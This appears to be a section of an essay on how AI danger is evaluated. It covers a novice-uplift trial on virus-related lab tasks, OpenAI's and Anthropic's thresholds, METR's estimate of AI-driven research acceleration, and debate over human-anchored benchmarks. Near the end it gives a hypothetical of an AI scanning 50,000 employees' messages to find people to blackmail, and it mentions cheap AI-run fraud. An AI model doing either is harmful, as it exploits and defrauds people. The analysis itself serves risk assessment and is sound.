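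Biologists have also tested how much AI helps people who lack the relevant skills. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices tried laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that chance easily explains.

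The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. So few people finished in either group that the researchers would probably have missed it if AI had doubled the true completion rate. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026, and no one has published results from a similar laboratory trial of newer models.

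Testing whether an AI helps novices succeed measures one real danger more directly than comparing the AI with experts. An AI could know less than every professional virologist and still be dangerous if it helped many more novices succeed. It could also outscore virologists on a written exam but add little danger if novices fail because they lack skill with a pipette.

### Thresholds in developers' rules

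AI companies publish rules about when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and several of their thresholds refer to what people can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "High" threshold for biology at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. The framework compares the model's help with what novices could do using the tools available in 2021.

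The fixed date is sensible because every step could look harmless if OpenAI compared each model with the one before it. If five models in a row each made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed, together they would make success more than five times as likely (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4).

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. The threshold is measured against the earlier pace of research rather than any person's skill. An AI could reach it by doing a great deal of the routine work of Anthropic's best researchers, without being a better scientist than they are.

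Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models hadn't reached that point, and invited METR to examine the claim. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the report, said the threshold seemed to have been crossed, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

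She may be right, but it is a close call. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, slightly below the threshold. But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025, so comparing them with people working without it would give a higher figure. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent estimate, so outsiders can't check it.

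### Beating experts and doing harm

An AI that matches experts on a test may be much less capable outside it. METR's original tasks have clear instructions, rarely punish mistakes and don't involve other people. Someone breaking into a real network has to decide what to look for, and one careless step may alert the people guarding it. METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

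Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations of METR's results suggest, based on data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. This is evidence against treating a time horizon in hours as a description of what AI can do in everyday work. It is weaker evidence about danger, because an attacker can often pick targets and tasks that suit the AI, while an employee has to do whatever the project needs.

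A test that flags a danger only when AI beats experts can also miss harm that takes only average skill. Much fraud, for example, is mediocre work, and an AI that does such work very cheaply could produce far more of it, especially if many copies run at once.

METR has proposed comparing humans and AI by cost, using an "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains this as the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the AI achieves more, even if people do better with more to spend. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, to make training 1 per cent faster, though METR calls that figure very uncertain. The expenditure horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300.

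For fraud, testers could compare how much a human gang and an AI each spend per victim. If the AI tricked half as many people per conversation, but each conversation cost a hundredth as much, it would spend a fiftieth as much per victim. It would still score below the gang on a test of persuasive skill alone.

### The case against human anchors

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should stop organising its tests around people. They see human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities that evolution shaped for survival, and say it seems general to us because we can't see which abilities we lack. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is good at chess only by human standards.

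Some researchers accept that human performance can be a useful reference point early in an AI's development. But an AI that learns by playing against itself or searching through huge numbers of possibilities can surpass people without imitating them, and tests built around human tasks may then measure the wrong things. These researchers propose measuring how quickly a system learns new tasks, including useful ones that no human can do.

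Safety testers usually start from what human criminals and soldiers do, so they could easily overlook a method of attack that no human could carry out. For example, an AI might read every message that a company's 50,000 employees have sent and work out who would be easiest to blackmail. No human job consists of doing that, so a collection of tasks drawn from human work wouldn't include it.

However, learning speed is a poor replacement for human performance when judging danger, because it doesn't show what a system can already do. A system that has slowly learned to break into power stations is more dangerous than a fast learner that hasn't started. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open how to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful. They define their goal partly as being able to learn to "exceed humans at any task humans can do", which nobody could check without measuring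 human performance.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives a reason to keep measuring tasks in human time, which is that it puts very different tasks on a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks without reference to people and can cover a wider range of abilities, but a government minister told that a model has gained ten points on it would not know how to respond.

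Human comparisons also matter because people have to respond to what an AI does. If a security team needs two days to find and close a hole in its network, an AI that can get through it in an hour is a problem for that team, whatever the best possible attacker could do. Testers could measure both times directly, without knowing how close either is to the fastest possible time.
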